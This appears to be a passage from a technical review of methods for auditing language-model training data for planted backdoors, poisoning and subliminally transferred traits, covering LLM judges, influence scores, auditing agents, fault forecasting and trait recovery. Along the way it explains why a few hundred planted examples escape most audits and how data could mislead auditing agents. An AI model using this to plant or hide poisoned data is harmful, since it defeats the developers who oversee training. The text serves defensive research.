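If the dataset contains 250 bad examples, a reviewer has to read about 12,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes 200 hours at a minute each. If it contains only 10, the reviewer has to read about 259,000, which takes more than two years of full-time work.

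The auditor also has to recognize a bad example when they see it. If they notice the trigger phrase in one planted example, though, they can find the rest with a text search. Finding one of ten unrelated bad examples would not help them find the others in this way.

A language-model judge can shorten the search. In Rosser and Lee's test, the judge flagged 97.3% of the bad examples and 2.7% of the good ones. Those rates are only illustrative, because half of that dataset was bad and the bad half was easy to recognize. At the same rates, the judge would flag about 243 bad examples and 27,000 good ones among the million, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged examples would be bad.

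That list would still help a human reader, who would need to read only about 330 flagged examples for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. With 10 bad examples in the million, they would need to read about 7,000. Deleting everything on the list is riskier. It would remove less than 3% of the data, but that would probably include many careful answers to dangerous questions, which a safety set needs. And if the harm doesn't show in the text, the list may be no better than a random sample.

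### Ranking examples by self-influence

An auditor can avoid naming a behaviour by using each example as its own query. The influence function then estimates the size of the example's self-influence as

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A high score suggests that the model could not have learned the example's answer from the rest of the data. The score is therefore suited to finding a lone example with strange content or a wrong label, but not 250 similar planted examples, because the model can learn each one's answer from the others. Like other influence estimates, the score can also be far too low for an example that the finished model has memorized, so it is safer to compute it on earlier checkpoints too.

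A high score doesn't show that an example is bad, because rarity alone doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Deleting everything unusual therefore lowers accuracy, as Feldman and Zhang found when they removed the most memorized images from ImageNet.

Deleting examples with high self-influence from alignment data would probably most affect cases like refusals of uncommon dangers or requests in less common languages, and the average benchmark score might hardly change. Self-influence is therefore more useful for choosing which examples an auditor should read than for deciding which ones a developer should delete.

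### Clustering changes in the model

Goodfire tried a search that starts from whatever changed in the model. The researchers had OLMo 2 answer random prompts from real conversations before and after DPO. As with the probe, they represented each change of answer as a difference in activations, and they did the same for each pair in a random sample of the training data. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every prompt and every pair, and reordered the resulting table to put similar rows and columns next to each other.

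Several clusters appeared, including one of formatting changes, one of longer greetings, and two of harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but answered afterwards. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance for one of the harmful clusters but refusal for the other, where the model had learned the opposite behaviour.

This would have shown an auditor with no prior suspicion that DPO had weakened the model's refusals, but Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions. The method is also unlikely to find a small group of examples, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 378,000 pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one member of a group of 250, and ordinary prompts would not contain the trigger.

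Clustering the training examples by their gradients would probably just group them by answer format, since *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* found that format dominated at every training stage and model size it examined.

Another approach is to check a long list of possible changes. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, built a direction for each of many values and compared it with the activation differences in OLMo 3's preference pairs. Without any training, the comparison predicted how the model's values would change during DPO, with a rank correlation of 0.741. However, most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and they think the method was probably just detecting that. Adding 250 pairs to 260,000 would also hardly change a prediction about the dataset as a whole.

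### Agents that inspect the data and the model

A more flexible approach is to let an AI agent form its own suspicions from the data and test them on the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning set and to the model before and after training on it. The agent could read individual examples, question both models, run code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt, such as by adding a suspected trigger to every request. It could also have a smaller model read the whole dataset, 100 examples at a time, and report anything suspicious. At the end, the agent gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

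The agent audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones, 20 times each. The malicious ones included backdoors, insecure code and harmful text in cipher. A standard content filter missed the attacks. The table shows how often the agent detected a malicious fine-tune when the threshold allowed false alarms in at most 1% or 5% of benign audits.

| Tools | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
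|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questioning | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questioning and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the whole set | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with summaries and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the model was nearly useless without the data, because the agent didn't know what to ask. Once the agent had read some examples, it could work out a trigger or even a cipher and use it in its questions.

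The detection rates at 1% false alarms are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so one or two high scores could determine the threshold. That is probably why adding summaries seemed to cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, while detection at 5% false alarms barely changed. Some of the false alarms were also reasonable, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1% would be a problem if malicious fine-tunes are rare. If one in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 audits would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious fine-tunes and raise about 1,000 false alarms. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits and then investigated further, detection using only reading and questioning rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, with no false alarms.

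One of the malicious sets contained ten planted examples among 990 ordinary ones. An agent that reads 20 random examples has an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten, and the auditing agent usually missed this attack until it had summaries of the whole set. It is unclear how well the method would scale, because in a set of a million examples the summarizer would have to process 10,000 chunks and would probably report many harmless oddities. A basic audit cost about \$1, compared with \$120 for the average fine-tune. Attackers may learn to design data that misleads an auditing agent.

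### Forecasting faults before training

Alignment Forecasting, published by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, tries to predict a model's faults before training. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given fault. To get the answers, the researchers trained the models on sets of 1,000 examples and tested them with 200 multiple-choice questions per fault.

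The forecaster begins with an agent that reads 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report. A second model then rates the data for each of the 16 faults. A simple regression combines the rating for the fault being forecast, how common that fault usually is after fine-tuning, how often the model already shows it, and the highest rating for any fault.

The forecaster was tested on new datasets and on five models stronger than those used to fit it. Given one case in which a fault appeared and one in which it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. The best general model that was simply asked for a forecast did so 65% of the time. On a test in which half the cases were positive, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged about 30%.

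A version of the forecaster that never read the training data still ranked 74% of such pairs correctly, mainly because some faults are much more common than others. But a fault's general frequency can't show which of two datasets is more likely to cause it, so the forecaster had to read the data to make that comparison.

The forecaster was much weaker at picking out individual examples. In a mixture that was one quarter flattering business advice and one quarter deliberately poor coding help, a classifier found 2% of the poor coding help without the forecaster's signals and 21% with them. The researchers also used forecasts to choose 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations to remove. On a multiple-choice test, this reduced misalignment more than removing 244 at random did in two models, but less than random removal did in GPT-4.1. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, removing the chosen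 conversations showed no clear benefit over leaving the data alone.

Each forecast requires a named fault, and Chen and colleagues leave predicting unknown faults to future work. The forecaster could screen for a long list of faults, but its forecasts would still depend on which examples the agent happens to read. If 250 of a million examples are bad, a sample of 200 has only a 5% chance of including any of them.

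People also find it hard to predict what a dataset will teach. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time. That is a good reason to have a model read the data, but the trials involved choosing between possible behaviours, which is much easier than naming an unknown one.

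### Subliminal learning

Some data contains nothing suspicious that a reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model trained only on these numbers became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misalignment can spread the same way, even after filtering removes every reference to the trait.

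Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$. Their outputs on some input then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap of this direction with the teacher's change is

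$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. If the models have different parameters, they don't share $J$ and the argument fails.

The evidence is mixed on whether the teacher and student models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number lists did not transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied models without assistant training, found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Transfer seems to be much more reliable with a shared base model, but not to strictly require one. The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a new model on text from an earlier version of it.

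The proof doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs only in its prompt, because its parameters haven't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the prompt acts like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Traits that steering could not induce also failed to transfer, which supports this explanation. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that Gemma and Llama students learned such a vector only when the teacher had been steered. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without it, so the mechanism may differ between models or methods.

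Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers contain meaning that a careful reader might find, such as more nines from a teacher that loves cats. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, so this result suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections that both models share.

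A few tokens may account for most of a trait's transfer from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss removes most of the transfer. But researchers have to know which traits to compare before they can find these tokens.

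*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, at least in open models. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Hu, Koyejo and Potts got a stronger effect without one by training only the table of numbers that represents each token (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026).

### Can attribution detect a hidden trait?

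Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on number lists from steered teachers and compared its average activations and gradients, both of which an auditor could compute before training. The activations showed no trace of the teacher's favourite animal, but the gradients pointed towards that animal's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. This makes sense because activations represent the text itself, while gradients show how the model would have to change to produce it.

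The result gives gradient methods only a small advantage over probes. Neither signal worked on data from prompted teachers. The researchers also had the correct vectors for comparison and doubt they could have identified the animals without them. Even a correct query might not be enough to predict what the student will learn. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

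Other methods recover the trait without knowing it in advance. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each dataset teaches somewhat different skills, but the trait should change the parameters in a similar way each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average parameter change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, then $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$ favours the part that stays the same. Amplifying this part makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations. The method recovered animal preferences without labels. However, it needs several datasets from the same suspect teacher, and it returns a direction even when there is no trait.

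Hu and colleagues need only one dataset and don't have to fine-tune the model. They look for the system prompt $s$ that makes the training answers most probable under the original model $\theta_0$:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\right]$$

If a teacher model wrote the answers under a prompt, that prompt gives the lowest expected loss. Searching directly over text is difficult, so the method first optimizes a prompt made of arbitrary numerical vectors. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

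The method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists, while a language model that read the examples and suggested prompts never did. It also worked on preference data. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000 to make a model flattering or malicious, though the individual pairs looked unrelated to either trait. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while random pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

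An auditor could use such a prompt as the missing query and then trace the behaviour it describes. But the method was much less reliable with steered teachers, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. When Hu and colleagues mixed the number lists with neutral ones, it succeeded only at roughly the concentrations that also changed the student. This suggests the method could detect a trait spread through much of a dataset. However, a single prompt can describe only a dataset's strongest effects, so it would be unlikely to mention a backdoor planted by 250 examples among a million.
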